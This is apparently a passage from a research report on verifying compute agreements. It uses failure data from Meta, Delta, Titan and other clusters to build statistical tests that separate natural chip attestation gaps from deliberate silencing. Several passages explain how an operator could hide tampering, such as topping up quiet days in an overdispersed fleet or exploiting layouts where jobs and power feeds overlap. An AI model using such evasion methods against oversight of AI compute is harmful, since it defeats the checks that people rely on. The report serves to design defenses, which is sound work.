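The best evidence of drift comes from two clusters of A100 chips at Meta, RSC-1 (about 16,000 chips) and RSC-2 (about 8,000). Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) studied 11 months of data from both in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*. They counted failures of jobs using more than 128 chips when either the scheduler attributed the failure to a node or an automated check had found a serious hardware or system fault at about the same time.

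RSC-1 had 6.50 failures per 1,000 node-days and RSC-2 had 2.34, although the two clusters share a design. Meta also replaced chips about three times as often in RSC-1. The researchers suggest that RSC-1's workloads, which included large language models, may have put more strain on the chips. RSC-2 mainly ran vision research. A verifier that used RSC-2 as the baseline for RSC-1 would have expected about 70 failures a month per 1,000 nodes but seen 195.

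RSC-1's own rate was no steadier. Its 30-day average ranged from about 2.5 to about 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days. Kokolis and colleagues identified several reasons:

- In late 2023, a driver bug was the largest source of job failures until a fix resolved it.
- In spring 2024, Meta added an automated check for missing connections to the file system, which then became one of the main recorded causes of failure.
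- In early summer 2024, faulty network links on a handful of nodes temporarily drove up the rate in both clusters.

The second of these was partly an artefact, because the file-system problem had probably existed before but nobody had been counting it. Changes in monitoring affect attestation gaps less, because the verifier counts the gaps itself. Still, Meta's system removes a node from service when it fails a check, so a stricter check will cause more gaps if repairs involve a reboot.

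If the example fleet's rate varied across RSC-1's range, an honest operator could have between 75 and 525 gaps a month, and 30 additional deliberate gaps would be very hard to detect.

One of Meta's results does fit the simple model. If nodes fail independently, a job's average time to failure should fall in proportion to the number of chips it uses. Jobs with eight chips ran for an average of 47.7 days before failing and jobs with 1,024 chips for 7.9 hours, which is close to the predicted ratio. But these are averages over 11 months, so they do not show whether failures came at a steady rate or in bursts.

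Failure rates in the Los Alamos systems also drifted over longer periods. In most systems, the rate dropped sharply during the first few months, as the power-law model predicts. In others, it rose for nearly 20 months before falling. Schroeder and Gibson attribute this to those systems being the first of their kind at the laboratory, which meant staff and users took a long time to develop the software and bring the machines into full use. A new type of AI chip could have the same pattern. Failures were also twice as common at the busiest time of day as at the quietest time of night, and nearly twice as common on weekdays as at weekends.

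A new generation of chips can also change which parts fail. On Delta, the small processor that had failed to respond 3,857 times on the A100s did so only three times on the H100s, and Cui and colleagues found no NVLink errors on the H100s. They credit closer integration of the chips and better drivers. But uncorrectable memory errors became more frequent, occurring every 88,768 hours on average on an H100, compared with every 283,271 hours on an A100, perhaps mainly because the H100 has 2.4 times as much memory. The H100 data cover less than five months near the start of the system's life. These H100s also come in a package that joins them to a CPU, so ordinary H100 servers may differ.

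The table puts the studies on a common scale. The figures for Los Alamos, Delta and the B200 cluster are converted from the published rates or counts.

| Cluster | Event counted | Events per 1,000 node-days |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, small nodes | Node outage | About 3 |
| Meta RSC-1, A100 | Failure of a large job, linked to a node or system fault | 6.50 |
| Meta RSC-2, A100 | Same | 2.34 |
| Delta, A100 | Critical chip error, after merging | 156 |
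| Delta, H100 | Same | 82 |
| B200 cluster | Failure event recorded by staff or software | 4.9 |

The example fleet's rate of 5 is realistic for failures that stop a node or a job. Delta's much higher figures come mostly from a broader definition of an event. A limit on attestation gaps would therefore mean little unless the agreement setting it also defined exactly what counts as a gap.

### How little 17 failures can calibrate

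The B200 cluster data are among the newest, but they include only 17 failures in 55 days. Even if those failures were Poisson, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from 2.9 to 7.9 per 1,000 node-days. For 1,000 nodes, that means anywhere from 86 to 236 expected gaps a month, so the verifier could not tell whether a threshold of 171 would trigger constant false alarms or almost none.

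The rates of individual causes are even less certain. Five of the 17 events were NVLink errors, but the expected number could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7. Lablup warns that its analysis of ten failures has limited statistical power.

The total also depends on what is counted. Besides the 17 events, Lablup reports 21 failures when it counts each affected node separately, 14 periods of cluster downtime and 23 training runs that ended abnormally. Each number is reasonable for its own purpose, but a verifier that took its baseline from one and its observed count from another could see an apparent excess of 50% or more.

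Estimating the failure rate to within about 10% (one standard error) requires 100 failures, which would take almost 11 months at this cluster's pace. RSC-1's rate changed sevenfold over a period of that length. A small cluster therefore cannot provide a baseline that is both precise and current, so the verifier would have to pool data from many clusters, which may not fail at the same rate.

### Failures without a known cause

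Honest operators often can't explain their failures. In most of the Los Alamos systems, the cause of 20–30% of failures remained unknown. When the laboratory introduced a new type of machine, more than 90% of its failures initially had no known cause, but that share fell below 10% within two years. In the B200 cluster, 4 of the 21 node failures had no known cause.

Meta's engineers also could not identify the cause of many hardware failures, even with better tools. Their automated checks ran every five minutes, and Kokolis and colleagues looked for any that had failed between ten minutes before a job crashed and five minutes after. In some cases no check had failed, probably because the node had stopped responding before it could run one. Such a node would presumably stop attesting too, so the failures most likely to cause gaps in attestation may also be among the hardest to explain.

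An operator could support its account with telemetry, the stream of temperature, power and activity readings from each chip. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, tested how much warning such readings give, on data from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 chips. Their system, Falcon, looks for changes over time and for chips that behave differently from others doing the same task on the same machine. It gave a warning in the 48 hours before the fault in 33% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of fault.

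An early warning would make a claimed fault more believable if the verifier had received the readings before the attestations went missing. The verifier could infer much less from the absence of a warning, since Falcon missed many real faults. Falcon also raised false alarms, and only 22% of its warnings for one type of power fault were correct. Some telemetry readings disappear for days in normal operation, so the verifier can't treat missing telemetry as further evidence of tampering.

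Hardware accounted for 41% of the ByteDance repair tickets, software for 46%, and problems with the building or its environment for 13%. A natural-failure model based only on chip hardware would therefore leave out more than half of this cluster's recorded faults.

### Putting the departures into one model

A natural-failure model for gaps needs to allow for repeat failures, bad nodes, shared causes and drifting rates. One simple form gives node i the following rate of gaps at time t:

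λᵢ(t) = r(t) × vᵢ × [1 + g(u)] + s(t)

Here r(t) is the fleet's underlying rate, which drifts. The multiplier vᵢ is high for bad nodes and averages 1 across the fleet. g(u) is the extra risk at time u after the node's last gap, and it shrinks as u grows. s(t) is the rate of shared events, such as power cuts, that interrupt every node in a failure domain at once. If r is constant, every vᵢ is 1, and g and s are zero, the model reduces to a Poisson process.

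The verifier can estimate g and s from a long record of gaps and a floor plan. Separating vᵢ from g is harder, because a node with three gaps in a month could be permanently bad or have had one failed repair. Drift in r(t) causes the most trouble for a test based on the total count, because the fleet's past record may be out of date and even a sister cluster can have a very different rate.

Drift also weakens such a test the most. Suppose the example fleet still averages 150 gaps a month, but its underlying rate varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 30%, which is small compared with the changes at Meta. The standard deviation of the monthly count then rises from 12 to about 47, and an honest operator would reach the threshold of 171 in about a third of months. To bring false alarms back to 5%, the verifier would have to raise the threshold to about 227, which would cut the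 power to detect one extra gap a day from 76% to about 16%. Monitoring a larger fleet would not help much, because a driver bug or a new workload can change the rate on every node at once.

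## Testing whether gap counts vary too much

Drift, repeat failures and shared outages all make gap counts vary more than they would under a Poisson process. A verifier can test for this without knowing how many gaps to expect, because the variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean.

### The dispersion test

The variance-to-mean ratio, or index of dispersion, averages 1 for Poisson counts. It is higher for overdispersed counts and lower for underdispersed ones. Fisher's dispersion test multiplies the index by one less than the number of counts. For n counts with mean x̄ and sample variance s², the statistic is

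X² = (n − 1)s²/x̄

If the counts are Poisson with a common mean, X² roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has an average of n − 1.

Suppose the example fleet's daily gap counts over 30 days have a mean of 5 and a variance of 12. The index is 2.4 and the statistic is 29 × 12/5 = 69.6. If the counts were Poisson, the statistic, with 29 degrees of freedom, would exceed 42.6 only 5% of the time and 69.6 about 4 times in 100,000, so the test rejects the Poisson model. The month's total is 150, exactly the expected number, so a test of the total would have found nothing unusual.

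The test responds to gaps bunched on the same days. If an operator adds 30 deliberate gaps at random times during the month, the counts are still Poisson and the index stays near 1, but it rises to about 2.4 if the operator adds ten gaps on each of three days. Ordinary failures can also raise the index. Three power cuts a month, each taking down a rack of ten nodes, would raise it to 2.8 if the fleet's average stayed at five gaps a day.

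With a month of data, the test will also detect the excess only about half the time if the true index is 1.5. Some departures from the Poisson model don't affect the index. *A note on goodness of fit testing for the Poisson distribution* (Khurodze and Roberts, 2025) reports simulations in which a version of Fisher's test detected ordinary overdispersion better than general goodness-of-fit tests did, but had little power against non-Poisson counts whose variance equaled their mean.

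### A Poisson process with a varying rate

The usual model for overdispersed counts is the negative binomial distribution. It arises when each day's count is Poisson but the rate λ varies from day to day according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive quantities. Gill (2006) derives it in *Lucia* while reanalysing the case against the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk.

Let the gamma distribution have mean μ and variance μ²/k. The probability of n gaps is the Poisson probability averaged over every possible rate:

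P(n) = ∫ [e^(−λ)λⁿ/n!] × [(k/μ)^k λ^(k−1) e^(−kλ/μ)/Γ(k)] dλ

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The terms containing λ combine into λ^(n+k−1)e^(−λ(1+k/μ)), and the integral of that expression from zero to infinity is Γ(n+k)/(1+k/μ)^(n+k). Substituting this gives the negative binomial:

P(n) = [Γ(n+k)/(n! Γ(k))] × [k/(k+μ)]^k × [μ/(k+μ)]ⁿ

The negative binomial distribution has mean μ and variance μ + μ²/k. The first term of the variance is Poisson variation, and the second comes from changes in the underlying rate. The rate varies a lot when k is small, and the distribution approaches a Poisson as k grows.

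For the example fleet, 12 = 5 + 25/k, so k is about 3.6. The chance of 15 or more gaps in a day is about 1 in 4,400 under the Poisson model and about 1 in 60 under the fitted negative binomial. The chance of at least one such day in 30 is 0.7% under the Poisson model and 38% under the negative binomial.

These probabilities are rough because 30 counts don't determine k precisely. *Negative binomial and mixed Poisson regression* (Lawless, 1987) gives a large-sample formula for the standard error of 1/k. In this example, 1/k is estimated at 0.28, with a standard error of about 0.14. Moving 1/k down or up by one standard error changes the chance of a 15-gap day from 1 in 60 to 1 in 180 or 1 in 36, respectively.

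### Choosing between tests

Fisher's test assumes that every day has the same expected count. If honest gaps are twice as common on weekdays as at weekends, the index will average about 1.35 even when the counts are Poisson on any given day. A score test can allow for this. The verifier first fits a Poisson model that gives each day its own expected count λ̂ᵢ, then compares the observed counts yᵢ with it. *The consequences of checking for zero-inflation and overdispersion* (2019) gives the statistic that Dean and Lawless proposed in 1989:

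T = Σ[(yᵢ − λ̂ᵢ)² − yᵢ]/√(2Σλ̂ᵢ²)

In a large sample of Poisson counts, T has a standard normal distribution. Smyth points out that a score test is often simpler than a likelihood-ratio test because it requires fitting only the null model, here the Poisson. When all the expected counts are equal, the score test reduces to Fisher's test. Lawless also notes that the score test applies to almost any mixture of Poisson distributions, so the rates need not follow a gamma distribution.

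The normal approximation is poor for short records, and Lawless advises against it for fewer than about 50 counts. In the example fleet, T is 5.1, for which the approximation would give a p-value of about 2 in 10 million, while the chi-squared calculation gave 4 in 100,000 for the same data. With only a month of counts, the verifier could instead estimate the p-value by simulating many Poisson records with the same expected counts and finding how often T is at least as large as the observed value.

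The likelihood-ratio test fits the Poisson and negative binomial models and doubles the difference between their log-likelihoods. Because 1/k cannot be negative, the best negative binomial fit in about half of large Poisson samples is the Poisson itself, and the statistic is zero. The 5% threshold is therefore 2.7 instead of the usual 3.8, as Jackman explains in *odTest function*, the documentation for a software version of the test. Even this threshold is too high for small samples. In simulations that Lawless reports, a nominal 5% test rejected only about 2% of Poisson samples of 30 counts.

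Fisher's test or the score test is therefore better for checking only whether counts are overdispersed. The likelihood-ratio test is more useful when the verifier needs the negative binomial model anyway, for example to calculate the chance of a day with very many gaps or to check whether k differs from its value in other fleets.

### Finding the source of the variation

The same 150 gaps can be counted by day, by node, or by node and day. Differences in failure rate between nodes don't affect the dispersion of the daily totals, because the sum of independent Poisson counts is Poisson even if their rates differ. Similarly, a failure rate that rises and falls equally for every node doesn't affect the dispersion of the node totals.

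The table shows the average index that each of four innocent causes would produce on its own in the example fleet. With 1,000 nodes, a node index above about 1.07 is significant at the 5% level.

| Cause | Index of 30 daily totals | Index of 1,000 node totals | Pattern by node and day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of nodes fail six times as often as the rest | 1.0 | 1.16 | Some nodes have several gaps, scattered over the month |
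| The whole fleet's rate varies from day to day (k = 3.6) | 2.4 | 1.0 | Many unrelated nodes have gaps on the same days |
| Three power cuts a month, each affecting a rack | 2.8 | 1.0 | Ten nodes in one rack have gaps at once |
| 7.2% of gaps lead to another on the same node within 24 hours | About 1.1 | 1.16 | Pairs of gaps on one node, hours apart |

The node totals can be used to detect bad nodes and failed repairs but not to tell them apart, because both give an index of 1.16. El-Sayed and Schroeder used a closely related chi-squared test to reject the hypothesis that the Los Alamos nodes had equal failure rates, and their result has the same ambiguity.

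Statisticians faced this problem long ago when studying industrial and transport accidents. Some people may be more accident-prone than others, or one accident may make the next more likely, which statisticians call contagion. If people have fixed but different risks drawn from a gamma distribution, their accident totals follow a negative binomial distribution. The totals also follow this distribution if everyone starts with the same risk and each accident adds a fixed amount to it. A good negative binomial fit therefore can't show which explanation is right.

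The timing of the gaps can help identify failed repairs. Bates and Neyman (1952), in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, assumed that each person has a fixed level of risk and that the rate of each kind of accident is proportional to it. They proved that, once a person's total number of accidents is known, the way it divides among the kinds does not depend on that person's risk. The same reasoning applies to gaps on different days. If a node has a constant gap rate and exactly two gaps in 30 days, the chance that they come within 24 hours of each other is 6.6%, however unreliable the node is. If a much higher proportion of nodes with two gaps had them that close together, that would suggest failed repairs.

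In the example fleet, bad nodes alone would produce only one or two close pairs a month, compared with about 11 at the Los Alamos repeat rate. The verifier needs the full node-by-day record to find these pairs, but an index calculated from its 30,000 cells would be almost useless. Nearly every cell contains zero or one, so the index would be close to 1 whatever the cause.

### Comparing with honest fleets

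Clusters without tampering also fail the Poisson test, so a verifier should check whether the gap counts vary more than those of comparable fleets it has good reason to trust.

Suppose such fleets have an average index of 2.0. Dividing the example's statistic of 69.6 by 2 gives 34.8, which a chi-squared variable with 29 degrees of freedom exceeds about 21% of the time. The result would then be quite ordinary, though its probability appeared to be 4 in 100,000 before the adjustment. The 21% figure is approximate and probably somewhat low, because the negative binomial has a long upper tail.

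The comparison also has to account for fleet size. If the whole fleet's rate varies from day to day with k = 3.6, doubling the number of nodes raises the mean to 10 and the variance to 38, so the index rises from 2.4 to 3.8 even though the hardware is no less reliable. In this case the verifier should compare k. But if the extra variation comes from power cuts that each affect ten nodes, a larger fleet has more of them and the index stays the same. Data from honest fleets of different sizes could show whether k or the index is the better basis for comparison.

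A single model can cover several fleets. *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings* describes a sick-leave monitoring system that fits one negative binomial model to the weekly counts from many sites. The model gives each site its own typical level and adjusts for trends and seasons across all of them. A similar model for gaps could account for one honest fleet failing more often than another, as Meta's two clusters did, and still estimate a common level of dispersion.

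### When the baseline already contains tampering

Fitting a model to the record under investigation can hide bursts of tampering as well as a steady excess. For the operator that adds ten deliberate gaps on each of three days, a negative binomial fitted to that month has a mean of 6 and a variance of about 14. This model gives a probability of about 1 in 33 for 15 or more gaps in a day, so the verifier would expect roughly one such day a month. The Poisson model that was correct before the tampering gives a probability of 1 in 4,400.

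One remedy is to estimate the model from an earlier period. This works only if the operator was honest then, so an agreement might begin with a few months of close inspection. Data from other, trusted fleets can also supply a baseline. Drift and differences between clusters limit both approaches.

Another option is a robust fit, which limits the influence of extreme days. According to *Robust estimators for generalized linear models with a dispersion parameter* (2017), outliers can make a negative binomial fit overestimate dispersion. The paper proposes fitting the final model to a subset of the data without large outliers.

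Public health agencies routinely deal with contaminated baselines, because past outbreaks can hide new ones. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method the UK Health Security Agency uses. The method fits a model to five years of weekly case counts and gives less weight to any week whose standardized difference from the model exceeds 2.58. The alarm threshold comes from a negative binomial distribution. During the Covid-19 pandemic, five years of history was a poor guide, so the agency switched to 42 days of daily counts. It left the latest 14 days out of the baseline, which kept a new outbreak from immediately raising its own threshold. The researchers couldn't measure how many outbreaks the new version caught, because nobody knew when and where all the outbreaks had occurred. A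 verifier would have the same difficulty measuring how much tampering a test catches.

Reducing the weight of unusual days doesn't always work. In the tampered month above, the three bad days inflate the estimated variance. If the verifier uses that variance to standardize the differences, a day with 15 gaps scores only about 2.0 and keeps its full weight.

Winsorising is less sensitive to this problem. It replaces the most extreme values, commonly the top and bottom 10%, with less extreme ones, according to *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios*. In a 30-day record, that means the three highest and three lowest counts, which would usually include all three days of tampering. But it would also remove the effect of three honest power cuts, so the next power cut would look extraordinary. For a fair comparison, the verifier would need to Winsorise the honest fleets' records in the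 same way, or remove confirmed power cuts from all of them. Winsorising doesn't help, whatever the percentage, if the operator tampers on most days.

### Counts that vary too little

Very steady counts can also be suspicious. In *Underdispersion*, Kobak (2022) found that Russia had officially reported between 790 and 799 Covid-19 deaths on every day of one week in September 2021. The daily counts had a mean of 794.7 and a variance of 10.6, whereas the Poisson model predicts a variance equal to the mean. Only seven of a million simulated Poisson weeks had a variance that low.

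Kobak then tested 100 weeks of data from 237 countries and territories. With so many tests, chance alone would produce many significant weeks, so a country counted as anomalous only if it had at least 15 significant weeks or four in a row. Seventeen countries met this standard for deaths and three more for cases. Excess deaths provided independent evidence that many of them were undercounting. Of the ten countries with the most excess deaths per reported Covid-19 death, the top eight had underdispersed figures. Kobak considered deliberate tampering the most likely explanation, but acknowledged other possible causes, such as a country reaching its testing capacity every day.

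An operator might produce steady gap counts by adding deliberate gaps only on quiet days. Suppose the example fleet's daily counts of honest gaps are Poisson, and whenever a day has fewer than five gaps, the operator adds enough to reach five. This would add about 26 gaps a month and reduce the index to about 0.35. The dispersion statistic would be around 10, well below the lower 5% limit of 17.7.

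Routine maintenance can have a similar effect. If technicians restart exactly three nodes every day and an average of two more fail at random, the index is 0.4. The verifier could check this explanation against a maintenance schedule submitted in advance.

If the fleet is naturally overdispersed, topping up quiet days is much harder to detect. If daily counts follow the negative binomial with k = 3.6, the same method would add about 40 gaps a month and reduce the index from 2.4 to about 0.9. Fisher's test would not detect the tampering, because the variance-to-mean ratio would be close to that of Poisson counts. A comparison with honest fleets could still reveal it if the verifier checked for unusually low dispersion as well as high. A goodness-of-fit test could too, since the record would contain no days with fewer than five gaps.

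## Testing whether gaps cluster by node or rack

Three power cuts a month and a failure rate that changes from day to day can produce similar variation in a fleet's daily gap counts, but the gaps occur in different places. A verifier with a floor plan can test whether gaps that begin together share a rack, power feed or switch more often than expected by chance.

### Bursts and the rack-affinity score

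Google built a test of this kind for its storage servers. *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (Ford, Labelle et al., 2010) analysed a year of records from tens of clusters, each with 1,000 to 7,000 nodes. The records resemble a log of attestation gaps because a monitoring system polled every node regularly and marked it unavailable if it stopped answering. The analysis included outages from planned work such as software upgrades but excluded those shorter than 15 minutes, which made up more than 90% of the total.

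"Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems" defines a burst as a series of failures in which each begins within 120 seconds of the next. In its data, 37% of failures belonged to a burst of at least two nodes. A failure unrelated to the others had an 8.0% chance of falling in such a burst by coincidence, and a 0.068% chance of falling in one with ten or more nodes. Most of the bursts therefore had a common cause.

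The window has to be longer than the interval between polls, or simultaneous failures can look separate. In the example fleet, a 120-second window would put about 1.4% of unrelated gaps into bursts by chance. If chips report only once an hour, the window must be at least an hour, and that share would rise to about 34%.

To check whether a burst is concentrated in certain racks, Ford and colleagues count the pairs of affected nodes that share a rack. If kᵢ nodes fail in rack i, the score is

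Σ kᵢ(kᵢ − 1)/2

They then compare the score with the scores of random bursts of the same size in the same cluster. The "rack affinity" is the probability that a random burst has a lower score, plus half the probability that it has the same score. It averages 0.5 for random bursts and approaches 1 for highly concentrated bursts.

Suppose five nodes in the example fleet go silent at once. They form ten pairs, and each pair has a 9 in 999 chance of sharing a rack, so the expected score is 0.09. The table shows every possible arrangement.

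| Gaps per affected rack | Same-rack pairs | Probability under random placement | Rack affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 91% | 0.46 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 8.6% | 0.96 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 0.12% | 0.999 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.07% | 0.9996 |
| 3, 2 | 4 | 6 in a million | Almost 1 |
| 4, 1 | 6 | 3 in a million | Almost 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 3 in a billion | Almost 1 |

About 9% of random bursts include at least one pair of nodes in the same rack, so a single such pair is unremarkable. Three nodes in the same rack would be hard to explain by chance.

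At Google, every burst of more than 20 nodes had a rack affinity above 0.7, and every burst of more than 40 nodes had one of at least 0.9. Among bursts of ten or more nodes, only 3% had every node in a different rack.

None of this is evidence of tampering. A failed switch that serves half a rack would stop attestations from five nodes in one rack, the arrangement with a probability of 3 in a billion. Google's racks failed once every 10.2 years on average, so an honest operator with 100 racks would see this kind of pattern about ten times a year. The test shows that the gaps share a cause, but the verifier still has to find out what it was.

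A high score can have a cause other than a fault in the rack. Ford and colleagues note that a bad batch of parts or a new software version can also produce one if technicians install it partly rack by rack. Maintenance was also a major source of outages, with planned reboots causing about six times as much unavailability as unplanned ones across all the clusters.

The timing of gaps within a burst also helps identify the cause. A power failure took out many nodes in quick succession, while a rolling reboot took out fewer at regular intervals. If an operator blames a power failure for gaps that began at regular 30-second intervals, the verifier should ask for more evidence.

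### Shuffling the record

Rack affinity assumes that every set of nodes is equally likely to fail. A permutation test can use more realistic assumptions and almost any statistic. The verifier calculates the statistic from the real record, then shuffles the record thousands of times in a way that should make no difference if location is irrelevant. If 40 of 9,999 shuffles give a value at least as high as the real one, the p-value is 41/10,000, or about 0.4%. (The real record counts as one of the arrangements.)

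Whether gaps appear to cluster by rack depends on whether the verifier shuffles individual gaps or whole nodes. Suppose rack 42 has seven gaps in a month, six of them on node 417 after a series of failed repairs. If the verifier scatters all 150 gaps at random across the fleet, a given rack gets seven or more only about once in 1,200 shuffles, so rack 42 looks suspicious. If the verifier instead moves whole nodes, along with their histories, to random positions, some rack has seven gaps in about three-quarters of the shuffles, because node 417 brings six wherever it goes. The second test shows one bad node and no sign of a rack problem.

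A similar mistake was possible on Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 18,688 graphics chips. Each of its cabinets held three "cages" of nodes, one above another. *Reliability Lessons Learned From GPU Experience With The Titan Supercomputer* (Tiwari, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) reports that single-bit memory errors were most common in the top cages. A few bad chips had caused this pattern, rather than height. The trend reversed when the researchers removed the ten chips with the most errors, and the errors were spread fairly evenly when they removed the 50 with the most.

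A verifier can also restrict the shuffling to similar nodes, for example by swapping login nodes only with other login nodes and old chips only with other old chips. This removes known differences between groups from the comparison, but it also hides any tampering that follows the same grouping. An operator that tampered with all its login nodes would escape this test.

The effect of maintenance is harder to remove. Diamond and Gilbert (2025), in *The Economics of Spatial Coordination in Critical Infrastructure Investment*, studied chip replacements at 12,915 positions in Titan. They estimate that staff were more likely to replace a chip if they had replaced another in the same cage in the previous period. This effect was about three times as strong as that of a neighbour failing in the current period, and staff also replaced many chips with no recorded failure. Diamond and Gilbert infer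 the staff's motives from the pattern of replacements, so an unrecorded defect shared by neighbouring chips could explain part of the pattern. Either way, honest maintenance would produce gaps that cluster by cage.

### Searching the whole floor

The verifier usually doesn't know in advance which rack to suspect. In the example fleet, a rack averages 1.5 gaps a month. The chance that a particular rack has seven or more in a month is about 1 in 1,100, but the chance that at least one of the 100 racks does is about 9%. An analyst who picks out the worst rack and calculates its p-value as if it were the only candidate will greatly overstate the evidence.

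The spatial scan statistic corrects for this search. Epidemiologists use it to look for local outbreaks of disease, usually by moving circles of different sizes across a map. For a data centre, the candidate areas could be single racks, rows of racks, and all the nodes on one power feed. If an area has c of the C gaps and the expected number is e, with c greater than e, its score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

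c ln(c/e) + (C − c) ln[(C − c)/(C − e)]

The ratio compares a model where the area has a higher rate of gaps than the rest of the fleet with one where the rate is the same everywhere. The score accounts for the expected count, so the verifier can compare areas of different sizes. Suppose the example fleet's racks stand in ten rows of ten. With 150 gaps in the month, a rack with seven gaps scores 5.4. A row with 30 gaps, where 15 are expected, scores 6.7, so it is the stronger candidate.

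The verifier compares the highest score anywhere on the floor with the highest score in each of many simulated records. Because it searches every simulated record the same way, the p-value accounts for the number of places searched. If the search covers all the racks and rows, random placement gives a maximum of at least 5.4 about 9% of the time and at least 6.7 about 2% of the time, so only the row would be significant at the 5% level.

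The simulated records used for this correction should come from the full natural-failure model. If the simulated gaps are independent but the real ones include repeat failures on a node and in its rack, as at Los Alamos, the scan will too often flag racks that haven't been tampered with.

Moran's I addresses a different question: do neighbouring places tend to have similar numbers of gaps? For n racks with counts xᵢ and mean x̄, it is

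I = (n/W) × ΣᵢΣⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here wᵢⱼ is 1 if racks i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of all these weights. The statistic is positive if racks with many gaps tend to stand beside others with many gaps. If location is irrelevant, it averages −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.01 for 100 racks. On a ten-by-ten grid where each rack's neighbours are those directly beside, in front of and behind it, a value above about 0.11 is significant at the 5% level.

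Moran's I can detect a gradual change across a room, such as slightly more gaps at the warm end than at the cool end, even if no single rack stands out. It can easily miss a single very bad rack among ordinary ones, which the scan statistic is designed to find. Neither test shows why some places have more gaps than others.

Instead of using floor distance, the verifier can set wᵢⱼ to 1 for racks on the same power feed or for racks joined by a cable. Comparing which definition gives the clearest pattern helps compare explanations, but trying several definitions is another search that needs a correction for multiple testing.

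### Heat and cables on Titan

Titan provides the best evidence that both kinds of neighbour matter. Its 200 cabinets stood in a grid of 8 rows and 25 columns, and researchers have records of the position and lifetime of more than 30,000 chips used between 2012 and 2019. Several studies focus on the same 19,319 older chips, of which 1,127 lost their connection to the node's main processor and 3,093 had memory errors too large to correct automatically. These are first failures of individual chips, so they are better evidence of lasting differences between locations than of bursts.

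Chips higher in the cabinet tended to fail sooner. Cool air entered at the bottom, and Tiwari and colleagues found that chips in the top cages were on average more than 10°F hotter than those in the bottom cages. Clark, Min and colleagues (2025) modelled the lost connections in *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions*. Compared with the top cage, the median time to failure in their model is about 1.9 times as long in the bottom cage and 1.3 times as long in the middle one. SSH-Net, a neural network that Min and colleagues described in 2026, ranked the cages in the same order for both types of failure without assuming a particular lifetime distribution.

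Failure rates also varied by cabinet. About 6% of all the chips lost their connection, but in some cabinets more than 15% did. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) observed in *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* that adjacent cabinets tended to have similar proportions of failures, the kind of pattern Moran's I measures.

Titan's network was a "folded torus", in which the cabinets formed loops and cables linked every other cabinet so that none had to run the full length of the room. As a result, rows 3 and 4 stood side by side but were three links apart, while rows 2 and 4 were directly linked. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) found that the pattern of failures across columns was clearer when the columns were in cable order instead of floor order. Across rows,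 chips near a wall had shorter lives than those near open space, perhaps because heat escaped less easily near the wall.

Most of the improvement in the model's fit came from letting each cabinet have its own level of risk. Modelling nearby cabinets as similar improved the fit further, but by much less. A verifier should therefore expect some honest cabinets to have a higher risk than their neighbours for no obvious reason.

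That model combined cable order and floor position in a single distance. Clark and colleagues separated them:

log lifetime = effect of position in the cabinet + v + w + random variation

The effect v depends on the cabinet's place on the floor and is similar for cabinets that are close together. The effect w depends on the cabinet's place in the network and is similar for cabinets separated by few cable links. The data favoured this model over one with only the floor effect by about 170,000 to 1. The model gives a probability of only 0.725 that the floor effect was the larger of the two. Random variation between individual chips had an estimated variance about five times that of the two effects combined.

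Clark and colleagues attribute the floor effect to heat and the network effect to the way Titan assigned jobs. The scheduler put each job on a mostly unbroken block of the network, so chips only a few links apart tended to run the same job. This explanation is plausible, but the model includes no record of which jobs ran where, and faults in the network equipment could produce a similar pattern.

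### Hardware boundaries and job boundaries

Power, cooling and switch failures should cause gaps among nodes that share equipment. An operator hiding a forbidden training run has a reason to silence the nodes doing that run, wherever they are. The most useful test therefore compares the gaps with two maps of the fleet, one showing which nodes share equipment and the other which nodes were working on the same job. For each burst of gaps, the verifier can count the pairs of silent nodes that share equipment and the pairs that were on the same job, then compare both counts with those from shuffled records.

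Gaps that follow a job can still have innocent causes. When one failed chip interrupts a training run, staff may reboot every node in the run before restarting it. A demanding job can also overheat or wear out the chips it runs on.

Tiwari and colleagues found that when a user's program crashed on Titan, every node assigned to it typically reported the error within five seconds. These errors formed stripes on the floor plan, with more in every other cabinet, because the folded network spread each job across alternate cabinets. A verifier with only the floor plan would have seen a strong pattern but could not have explained it.

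The two maps are useful only where they differ. Suppose a job uses 200 of the example fleet's 1,000 nodes, and eight of those 200, but no other nodes, stop sending attestations at the same time. One explanation is that a voltage dip on a power feed knocked out eight of the feed's nodes at random. The other is a cause connected with the job, which could affect only the job's nodes. The table gives the likelihood ratio between these two explanations for three layouts.

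| Nodes used by the job | Racks on the power feed | Chance that a dip hits only the job's nodes | Likelihood ratio in favour of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in every rack | 1 to 25 | 1.6 in a million | About 630,000 |
| All of racks 1 to 20 | 1 to 25 | 16% | About 6 |
| All of racks 1 to 20 | 1 to 20 | 100% | 1 |

The location of the gaps nearly rules out the power feed in the first layout but is uninformative in the third. Operators have good reasons to choose layouts like the third, because chips that are close together on the network can exchange data faster. Titan's folded cabling partly separated jobs from areas of the floor, which would help distinguish a problem with a job from a cooling fault. But it did not separate jobs from the network, so a faulty group of links could affect much the same nodes as a problem with a job.

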